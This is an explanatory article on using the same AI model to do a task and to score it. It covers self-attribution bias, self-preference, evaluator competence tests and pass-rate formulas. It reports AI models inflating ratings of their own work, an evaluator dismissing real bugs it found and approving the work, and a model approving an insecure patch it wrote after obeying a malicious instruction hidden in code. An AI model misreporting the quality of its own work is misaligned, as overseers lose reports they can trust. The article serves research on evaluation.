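# Using the same AI model to do a task and to score it

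## One model in two roles: where it happens and what can go wrong

Same-model evaluation means using one AI model both to do a task and to score the result. The model doing the task is the actor, and the model scoring the result is the evaluator or, in most of the research literature, the judge. Developers began to use large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) as judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what LLMs produce, such as an essay or a data analysis, has no answer key. The model already doing the task is an obvious candidate for judge because it is available and should know roughly as much about the task when scoring it as when doing it.

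In a simple example from *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects with tests that a correct fix must pass. They gave a model the issue and the relevant files, had it write a patch (a set of changes to the code), and asked the same model to rate the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. They used the test results as the reference label, meaning the verdict they treated as the truth.

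Good ratings should be higher for patches that pass the tests than for patches that fail. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the model rated its patch in a new conversation, as code that a user had pasted in, AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch one turn after writing it in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The two groups became harder to tell apart because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

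### Where one model fills both roles

Many agents work in a loop in which the model attempts a task, gets a verdict and tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design of this kind with three roles. The actor produces an attempt, and the evaluator scores it. A self-reflection model reads both the attempt and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory of one to three notes, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes the work.

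The evaluator in Reflexion was not always an LLM. For questions with known answers, Shinn and colleagues used exact matching. For household tasks in a simulated text world, they tried both an LLM classifier and a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection if the agent had repeated itself for more than three cycles or taken more than 30 actions. For programming tasks, the model judged itself indirectly, by writing up to six unit tests for the problem that its code was then run against. The design is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a popular architecture that runs one LLM under different prompts, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds Reflexion's evaluator and self-reflection roles into an agent for household devices.

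OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes pull requests (proposed changes that wait for approval) and also reviews them. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. GitHub (2026) added a self-review step to its Copilot coding agent.

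The Codex reviewer might be lenient toward code that Codex wrote. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often its comments led the author to change the code. On pull requests written entirely by Codex, 46% of comments did, against 53% on pull requests by humans. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but concede that the two sets of code differ. This comparison covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it would miss problems that a lenient reviewer left unmentioned. Their test on known bugs is more relevant, and there the reviewer found a consistently larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Leniency could explain that gap, but so could Codex's bugs being harder to find.

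Benchmarks combine the two roles less deliberately, when a judge is also one of the models being tested. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that real users had sent to a scientific AI service, and had three LLM judges score every run. Two of the judges, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, were among the nine models. The team removed model names from everything the judges could see, but the writing style remained, so a judge could still respond to its own style.

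### Degrees of sameness

The two roles are closest when they share a conversation, so that the work appears among the evaluator's own earlier turns. This arrangement appeals to developers because a follow-up question is easy to implement and can reuse computation already stored for the conversation. The lower AUROC figures above come from this arrangement. Telling the evaluator who wrote the work seems to matter little. When Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a fresh conversation and varied only whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared when the patch was in the model's own turns and the model had actually written it.

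A fresh conversation with the same model removes that problem, but the evaluator still has the same training as the actor, and so the same gaps in what it learned. An engineer at Anthropic who had Claude build web applications used separate Claude agents to generate and judge the work, because agents asked about their own work tended to praise it even when a human could see that it was mediocre. Separation helped, since a standalone evaluator was much easier to tune to be sceptical than the generator was, but the evaluator was still too lenient. In early runs it identified real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and the engineer needed several rounds of prompt changes to get reasonable grading. This is one practitioner's account, without a measured comparison, but it is consistent with the broader view that a new conversation is a partial remedy.

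A model may also score the work of another model in its family, meaning one from the same developer or lineage. Favouring a relative's output is called family bias. In K-Bench, gpt-5.6-sol ranked its sibling gpt-5.6-luna second of the nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether this was family bias or a disagreement about quality. Some developers now use a reviewer from a different family. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review*, GitHub offers a reviewer that runs on an OpenAI model when a Claude model is doing the work.

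### Scoring formats

In a **pairwise choice**, one of several forms of evaluation, the evaluator sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. This ranks the outputs but doesn't show how good either is, since the better one may still be wrong. If one of the outputs is the evaluator's own, any favour it shows that output directly reduces the other's chance of being picked.

A **direct score** rates one output on its own. K-Bench's judges gave whole numbers from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, with written descriptions of several points on the scale. An 8 meant work that a domain scientist would accept with minor edits. The difficulty is that a judge may set the bar for an 8 too high or too low. Brueckner and colleagues note that the best-known validations of LLM judges compared them with human preferences between responses, which is weak evidence that a judge will set a pass mark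 where an expert would.

A **rubric of yes/no criteria** breaks the question into smaller ones and counts the answers. In the Anthropic project, the two agents agreed before each stage of the build on what "done" would mean, and the agreement for one stage listed 27 criteria for a game's level editor alone. Narrow questions leave less room for taste, though somebody still has to write criteria that cover what matters. (The word "rubric" is used loosely in this literature. K-Bench has one too, but its judges fill it with graded scores.)

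Direct scores and rubrics both reduce to a plain accept or reject once someone sets a threshold. That reduction makes the evaluator's errors countable.

### Capability mismatch and self-preference

Capability mismatch is a difference in skill between the evaluator and the actor that is large enough to make the evaluator miss real errors or reject good work. A weak judge passes a flawed proof because it cannot detect the flaw. It may also reject a correct solution because the approach is unusual.

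Self-preference means that a model scores its own output higher than the quality warrants, beyond the errors it makes on comparable output by others. Researchers have documented this tendency in LLM judges since 2023. A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, because its answers are better. If an evaluator accepts a false claim in its own output but would accept the same claim from anyone, the error comes from ignorance rather than favouritism. Khullar and colleagues distinguish their own effect from self-preference, calling it self-attribution bias because their experiments keep the work fixed and change only its apparent author.

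A developer who worries that the evaluator is too weak can replace it with the actor's own model. This closes the gap in knowledge, but the evaluator may then favour work that shares its style and assumptions. Using an outside model can reduce this favouritism, but if the actor is among the strongest models available, most outside models will know less than it does.

Using the same model also does not guarantee a competent evaluator. Checking work is a different task from doing it, and can be easier. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually takes only a few targeted checks. But a model can also check work badly for reasons unrelated to who did the work. Anthropic's evaluator at first tested the applications superficially and missed bugs in edge cases, although the same model could build the applications.

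### From verdicts to a pass rate

Two numbers describe an evaluator that accepts or rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. Let p be the actor's true success rate. Accepted outputs then come from two places: the correct ones, a share p of the total, get through at the rate TPR, and the incorrect ones, a share 1 − p, get through at the rate 1 − TNR. Adding the two gives

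**reported pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation using the medical-testing terms sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (TNR). Its extreme case is an evaluator that accepts everything, which has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0, and a reported pass rate of 100% whatever the actor does.

Their more realistic example has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. An actor that succeeds 30% of the time then gets a reported rate of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48%, and one that succeeds half the time gets 60%. At a true rate of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is correct. Above 75%, the reported rate is too low, so an actor with a true rate of 90% gets 84%. Although the evaluator accepts three in ten bad outputs, it underrates a very good actor because that actor produces few bad outputs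 to accept by mistake and many good ones to reject by mistake.

The identity also shows how a weak evaluator understates the differences between actors. If its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are the same for two actors, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. The multiplier is 0.6 when the rates are 0.9 and 0.7, but only 0.2 when both are 0.6, which reduces a true lead of 30 points to 6.

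Self-preference occurs when the evaluator's TPR or TNR depends on which model wrote the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator's own model and another model each succeed half the time. The evaluator has a TPR of 0.9 for both, but its TNR is 0.7 on the other model's work and 0.5 on its own. It would then report a success rate of 60% for the other model and 70% for its own, even though the two succeed equally often.

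### What the score is for

How much harm an error does depends on how the score is used. One use is to judge a system's **absolute level**, meaning whether it is good enough. An evaluator that is equally strict or equally lenient with every system still gives a wrong answer here. K-Bench's judges ranked the nine models almost identically (Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings), but the judges' average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. No model reached 8, the score for acceptable work, according to gpt-5.6-sol, but two did according to each of the other judges. No human scored the runs, so the study can't show which judge's standard was correct.

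For a **ranking of actors**, an error that affects all of them equally matters much less. It may shrink the gaps between their scores, but it doesn't change the order as long as TPR + TNR stays above 1. An error that varies with the actor, such as self-preference, can change the order. gpt-5.6-sol was the only K-Bench judge to rank itself first, while the other two judges ranked claude-opus-5 first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in a near tie, even a modest bias left after correction can indicate the wrong winner.

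When the score is used to **accept or reject single outputs**, a good average is not enough, and the right balance between missed problems and false alarms depends on the harm each does. A reviewer that flags good code wastes a developer's time, and if it does so often, the developer learns to ignore it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that their deployed reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. For the automatic checks used in training they wanted the reverse, because nobody has to deal with a false alarm there. A model that favours its own work is more likely to miss problems in it, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. In one experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the model had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code and written an insecure patch. Self-attribution made it five times more likely to approve that patch.

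The remaining use is **feedback to the actor**, where an error changes the work that comes next. In Reflexion's programming loop a false rejection was fairly cheap. The actor got another attempt, and its reflection might notice that the test was at fault. A false acceptance ended the loop and submitted the wrong answer. Shinn and colleagues could see the difference between two sets of Python problems on which the base model, GPT-4, started from about the same accuracy, 80%. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were in fact wrong, and the loop raised accuracy to 91%. On MBPP the figure was 16.3%, and accuracy fell to 77%. (These percentages are shares of the accepted solutions, so they cannot go into the identity as 1 − TNR, which is a share of the incorrect ones.)

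Having no usable verdict was even worse. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, the full loop reached 68%, against a baseline of 60%. Without the self-written tests, it dropped to 52% because the agent could not tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits.

Feedback also shifts the work towards the evaluator's preferences. The Anthropic engineer found that a phrase about "museum quality" in the grading criteria pushed the designs towards one look. Scores generally rose with each iteration, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one.

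## Testing whether an evaluator is capable enough for the actor

An evaluator that can solve a problem can score an answer simply by working out its own and comparing the two. A weaker evaluator often tries this, gets a wrong result, and rejects a correct answer because it doesn't match. If it can't get a result at all, it can judge only surface features, such as whether the steps are consistent and the writing sounds confident, so it misses errors in fluent, consistent answers.

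Developers often don't check whether their evaluator is good enough. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on LLM judges, lists "LLMs as capable evaluators" among the assumptions that researchers adopted before testing them properly. It cites earlier experiments in which judges replaced the criteria in the prompt with their own reading of them, and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

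### Stronger actors make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured both kinds of failure using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model served as both actor and evaluator, which gives 225 pairings, 15 of them a model judging itself. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language, all with known answers. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate across models to measure how easy the problem was. An evaluator saw the problem and one solution but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

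As the problems got harder, evaluators accepted fewer correct solutions, which lowered the TPR, while the TNR showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning shows that this was partly because they made mistakes when solving the problems themselves. In one puzzle, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which match, and the bags end up with the same contents if he moves either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as evaluator, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini look for such mistakes in a large sample of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained an error in GPT-4o's own solution.

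As actors got stronger, the main change was a fall in the TNR, the share of wrong solutions that the evaluator rejected. The comparison used only problems for which every actor had produced at least one wrong solution. On mathematics, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Family bias may account for some of this drop, since Qwen3-32B and the evaluator come from the same developer, but nearly all evaluators showed the same downward trend in all three subject areas. The TPR, the share of correct solutions that the evaluator accepted, was mostly above 0.7 and rose towards 1 with stronger actors.

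Zhou and colleagues traced the trend to the kind of error each actor makes. Weak actors often leave signs that an evaluator can spot without solving the problem. For example, when asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum. It later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%, and the evaluator rejected the solution. Strong actors are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradiction, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors became less frequent as the actors got stronger. The check itself relied on an LLM judge, though whether a solution contradicts itself is a much narrower question than whether it is correct.

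By the pass-rate identity, such a drop in TNR can give two equally good actors very different reported pass rates. If both actors succeed half the time on a set of problems and the TPR is 0.95 for each, then with the TNRs above the evaluator would report a pass rate of about 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and 89% for Qwen3-32B. A reader could easily mistake this gap for favouritism or a real difference in skill.

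The pattern held for an evaluator with 235 billion parameters and for two evaluator prompts very different from the original. It also held for two "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, although these did get better at catching errors as problems became easier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computing effort between producing answers and checking them, reports that fixed suites of software tests, like LLM judges, pass a larger share of wrong programs as the model writing the programs improves.

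### Whether skill at a task carries over to judging it

People who choose the actor's own model as evaluator assume that a model able to do a task can also judge it. Zhou and colleagues found support for this across models, as those that solved more problems also had higher balanced accuracy as evaluators (the average of TPR and TNR, 0.5 for guessing). The link was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where the correlation was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 even as the evaluators' own skill rose. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their scores as evaluators differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve an easy problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

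Someone using an evaluator also needs to know which individual verdicts to trust. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined individual verdicts from 11 judges on 21 tasks, sampling 100 items per task. The tasks covered general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, and conversation and writing. Three actors, mostly weaker than the judges, answered every item. The judges answered the same items and, separately, judged the actors' answers as correct or incorrect.

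A higher F1 score on questions a judge can answer doesn't by itself show that it judges those questions better, because F1 also depends on how many of the answers are correct. On MMLU Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% when judging questions it had answered correctly, and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a share p of the answers is correct, a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 89% when p is 80% and 33% when p is 20%. Actors tend to get the same questions wrong as the judge, so a judge with no ability could show a gap this large.

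Lin and colleagues therefore split the items again, by whether the actor's answer was correct. The judges did much better on correct answers whether or not they had solved the question themselves, because they leaned towards accepting. Averaged over the datasets, the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 points, depending on the judge. To remove this effect, the team calculated a partial correlation for each judge and dataset. Let G record whether the judge solved the item, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the actor's answer was right. Then

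**r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]**

A correlation near 0 means that, with the correctness of the actor's answer held fixed, the judge is about equally likely to reach the right verdict whether or not it solved the item itself. Of the 33 correlations in the main results, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer, and that the correctness of the answer being judged affects the outcome more.

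"Largely independent" is somewhat too strong. Correlations between yes/no outcomes are often low when one outcome is rare, and on the arithmetic problems the best judges made so few mistakes that there was little to correlate. The correlation also pools right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts most answers will be right about the correct ones whatever it knows, so any benefit from knowing more should appear mainly on the wrong ones. Even there, knowledge was not enough for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3, which scored only around 60% on wrong MMLU Pro answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

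Chen and colleagues (2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*) found a strong correlation between how well models do a task and how well they judge answers to it. But they compared models by overall accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues compared items within a single judge. The two results can both be true, because a better model may solve more items and judge more items correctly even if the items it misjudges are not the ones it fails to solve.

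How much checking helps also depends on the type of task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. A finished Sudoku grid takes far less work to check than to fill in, but confirming the answer to a question about a scientific fact takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

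### Letting the evaluator use its own answer

Lin and colleagues propose a remedy called self-reference-guided evaluation. The judge first answers the question itself. The judging prompt then includes that answer as a reference and instructs the judge to compare the actor's answer with it. This method raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average, and with it, 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5.

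Some of that increase follows from the method itself. A judge that compares everything with its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right and wrong when it isn't. This helps in choosing a judge, because accuracy on the task then predicts accuracy at judging. On MMLU Pro, however, the method improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ on other datasets. Below it, the judge's own wrong answers do more harm than good, as GPT-4o's did in the puzzle about the balls.

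None of the judges in this experiment scored its own work. The method has an obvious weakness when the evaluator and the actor are the same model, because the reference is then just another attempt by the actor. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on 90% of its attempts. An evaluator that solves the question again and compares the answers will accept that wrong answer 90% of the time. The second attempt can expose an occasional slip or a guess, because those tend to vary between attempts, but not an error the model makes consistently. Reusing the actor's original answer as the reference would be worse, because it would always match.

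### What using the same model guarantees

Using the same model rules out some mismatches. The evaluator has the same knowledge of facts and tools as the actor and can read equally long documents. A smaller, different model might lose track of a long agent transcript or mistake an unfamiliar command for an error. But the evaluator also needs the information and tools the actor had. An evaluator that is given a patch without the rest of the code, or that can't run the tests, is at a disadvantage whichever model it uses.

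An evaluator that is the same model as the actor also lacks the same knowledge, and the actor's wrong answers are concentrated where that knowledge is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator rejects 80% of wrong answers to questions it can usually solve but only 30% of wrong answers to questions it usually fails. If another model's errors are split evenly between the two groups, the evaluator's TNR (the share of wrong answers it rejects) is 55% for that model. If nine in ten of the evaluator's own errors come from questions it usually fails, its TNR for its own work is 35%. In this example, the evaluator doesn't favor its own answers, but it rejects fewer of its own errors because more of them are on questions it usually fails.

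Measurements by Lu and colleagues fit this account. As models got better at solving problems, they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of those from other model families. Checking their own work also improved their results less than any other arrangement. One reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so any remaining errors are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Lu and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and counting phrases is a rough way to test it.

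*Variation in Verification* and *Do Before You Judge* tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 cover newer models, but on narrower tasks. *PROVE* (2026) proposes a method for detecting unsupported answers to questions about medical images. In its tests, GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models each did worst when verifying their own answers. GPT-5.4 reached an AUROC of 0.80 on its own answers, and the other three reached between 0.64 and 0.65. Capability still matters, since GPT-5.4 was also the best verifier overall.

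*Verification Mirage* (2026), which also studies medical images, separates a model's leniency towards its own errors from its general leniency. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was, how easily each model's errors passed, and which dataset a question came from. Shared blind spots or a preference for a familiar style could explain this result, and telling them apart takes a different kind of experiment.

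Evidence from programming is thinner. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether two frontier judges could tell their own correct solutions to short Python problems from their faulty ones that had passed a weak set of tests. Both could do so only weakly. One of them, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.64 on its own programs and 0.79 on those of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The gap may simply reflect that the small model's mistakes were easier to see, as the results of Zhou and colleagues would predict.

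### Running a competence test

The test is to label a sample of the actor's outputs, run the evaluator on them, and count its errors separately for correct and incorrect outputs. The sample has to come from the actor itself because another model's errors may be much easier to catch. Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate was 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes, four times its rate on Qwen3-32B's. For the same reason, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the evaluator again whenever the actor changes.

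The reference labels should come from something other than the evaluator's model, such as software tests, an answer key or a qualified person. People who label outputs shouldn't see the evaluator's verdicts, and they need to check the outputs it accepted as well as those it rejected. Otherwise they won't find the errors it missed.

*D3-Gym* (2026), which presents a collection of data-analysis tasks drawn from scientific research, used GPT-5.2 to judge outputs. One author independently labelled 52 of these outputs and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 48. In the other four cases, GPT-5.2 rejected an output that the author accepted. The published rates imply 31 acceptable outputs and 21 unacceptable ones, so the TPR was 27/31 (87%) and the TNR was 21/21 (100%). The team wanted to keep bad tasks out of its collection, so rejecting a good output was less harmful than accepting a bad one.

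But 52 outputs leave a lot of uncertainty: the 95% confidence interval for the TPR runs from about 71% to 95%, and an evaluator that accepts 13% of bad outputs would still reject all 21 of them about one time in twenty. The main limit is usually the number of incorrect outputs. At a TNR of around 0.7, the margin of error is about ±13 points with 50 incorrect outputs and about ±6 with 200. An actor that succeeds 90% of the time has to produce about 500 outputs to yield 50 errors. Including more of the harder items produces errors faster, but makes the sample unsuitable for estimating the actor's overall success rate.

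Planting errors can also supply enough flawed answers for a test. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o insert one of four kinds of error into correct answers, then asked seven judges to pick the better version of each pair. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 90%, but it was right on only 59% of the pairs in which the flawed answer left out an important qualification. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on about 70% of those pairs. An average over all kinds of error would have hidden this. When Li and colleagues used a different model to plant the errors, the judges' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same in most conditions. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing evaluators than for estimating the TNR an evaluator will have on real work.

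The next step is to break the results down by difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an LLM checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Forecasts of a system's performance on SWE-bench were off by 5.4 points when they used a single pair of error rates for all issues, and by 2.7 points when the rates could vary by issue. When success rates aren't available, Zhou and colleagues estimate difficulty from how much a model's answers vary. They draw K answers from a small model and calculate the share p of the answers that each distinct answer accounts for. The difficulty is −Σ p log p divided by log K, which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. Their main findings about difficulty held up when they used this measure with eight answers per question. However, a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way will look easy.

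The results should also be split by whether the evaluator can solve the item itself, because each combination of result and solving ability points to a different problem. To measure that ability, the evaluator should attempt each item several times in fresh conversations, without seeing the actor's output.

| | Low TPR (rejects correct outputs) | Low TNR (accepts incorrect outputs) |
|---|---|---|
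| Evaluator usually solves the item | The prompt may be too strict or unclear | The evaluator knows enough but isn't checking carefully |
| Evaluator usually fails the item | It may be comparing outputs with its own wrong solution | It lacks the knowledge or skill to see the error |

A better prompt may help with the problems in the top row, but those in the bottom row need a stronger evaluator, an answer key or a tool that can run the work. In same-model evaluation, most incorrect outputs will fall in the bottom row, so a good overall TNR that comes mainly from the top row is a poor predictor of how well the evaluator will do in use.

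Candidate evaluators should judge the same outputs, with the same prompt and settings that will be used in practice. This matters particularly for agents, where a judge may have to check a long piece of work against a long list of criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even frontier judges made substantial errors when checking research reports and coding work. Weaker judges were also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and checking several criteria at once saved effort but was somewhat less accurate.

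Plain accuracy is a poor basis for the comparison when the actor is usually right. Take an actor that succeeds 90% of the time and an evaluator with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.2. Its verdicts are right 87.5% of the time, which sounds respectable, but accepting everything would be right 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest a measure they call verifier gain, which is the precision of the evaluator minus the actor's success rate:

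**gain = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)] − p**

This shows how much higher the success rate is among accepted outputs than among all outputs. For the evaluator just described, the gain is 1.4 points. An evaluator with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, judging an actor that succeeds half the time, is right on only 80% of outputs but has a gain of 25 points. Lu and colleagues tested the measure by having actors retry up to ten times until the evaluator accepted an answer. It predicted the actual improvement well, so it suits evaluators used to decide when to retry. For a safety check, where one missed error may do serious harm, the TNR itself is the number to compare.

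The largest available model isn't always the better evaluator. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as evaluators, using half of the problems to choose between them and the other half to check the choice. GPT-4o was clearly better on hard problems, but the two were close on the very hardest, so the cheaper model would do there, though neither helped much. They were also close when the actor was strong, again because both missed most of its errors.

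An outside evaluator also has to be capable enough to judge the actor's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ten ways of reviewing a model's work. A strong reviewer from another model family had an F1 of 32%. A lightweight outside reviewer scored between 24% and 27% depending on the prompt, which was no better than the model's ordinary review of its own work, at 27%. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, including the strong outside reviewer's lead over the best form of self-review.

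## Measuring self-preference separately from quality and incompetence

Researchers can't observe self-preference directly, so they estimate it by removing the effects of quality and incompetence from the scores a model gives its own work, although the simplest measures don't remove either effect.

### Own scores against scores for others

The usual starting point is the average score a judge gives its own outputs minus the average it gives all other outputs. In a pairwise evaluation, the equivalent is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own output. These measures are easy to compute because they need only the judge's own verdicts. But a fair judge would also score its own outputs higher if they were better, so a positive gap doesn't show bias.

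In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges scored their own selections above those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, they found no significant self-preference.

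The win rate can mislead in the other direction too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, but the other judges ranked them even lower, which suggests self-preference despite the low win rate. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that developers may deploy a biased judge because they assume that a capable model must be objective.

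### Comparison with known answers

Reference labels show which output was better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of task with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH-500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python problems with tests (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, and could declare a tie. If it picked a different winner each time, the result counted as a tie.

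The most informative comparisons are those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. From these, Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated two rates:

- The **legitimate self-preference ratio** is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its answer was the correct one.
- The **harmful self-preference propensity** is the share of comparisons with a wrong answer by the judge and a correct one by the other model in which the judge still picked its own.

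On MATH-500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were justified (the legitimate ratio), but when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time (the harmful rate). Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 comparisons, and the model's own answer is right in 90 of them. If it votes for itself in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong, then 88 of its 96 self-votes (92%) are justified, but its harmful rate is 80%.

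Among the eleven judges, those that performed better on a task voted for themselves more often (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82), and most of those extra votes were deserved. The harmful rate also rose with performance, most clearly on MATH-500 and MMLU. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for themselves is mostly justified, but that these models are more biased than weaker ones when they make a mistake.

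The measure doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. When a strong model gets a problem wrong, the problem is probably hard, and the model found its wrong answer convincing enough to give. As a judge, it might have picked the same answer even if another model had written it. Known answers rule out the possibility that the judge's output was better, but they don't show whether authorship contributed to the judge's mistake.

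*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for a judge's general leniency by dividing the rate at which it overrates its own outputs by the rate at which it overrates those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The calculation leaves out other models from the judge's family, because family bias would raise the second rate and hide some of the self-preference. The remedy is partial because it compares errors on different questions, and a model's own errors tend to fall on the questions it understands least.

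### Gold judgments from outside models

Essays and advice have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as a "gold judgment". The paper measures self-preference with the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives those same answers.

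The idea rests on a simple model of a pairwise choice. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Averaged over all prompts,

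**DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]**

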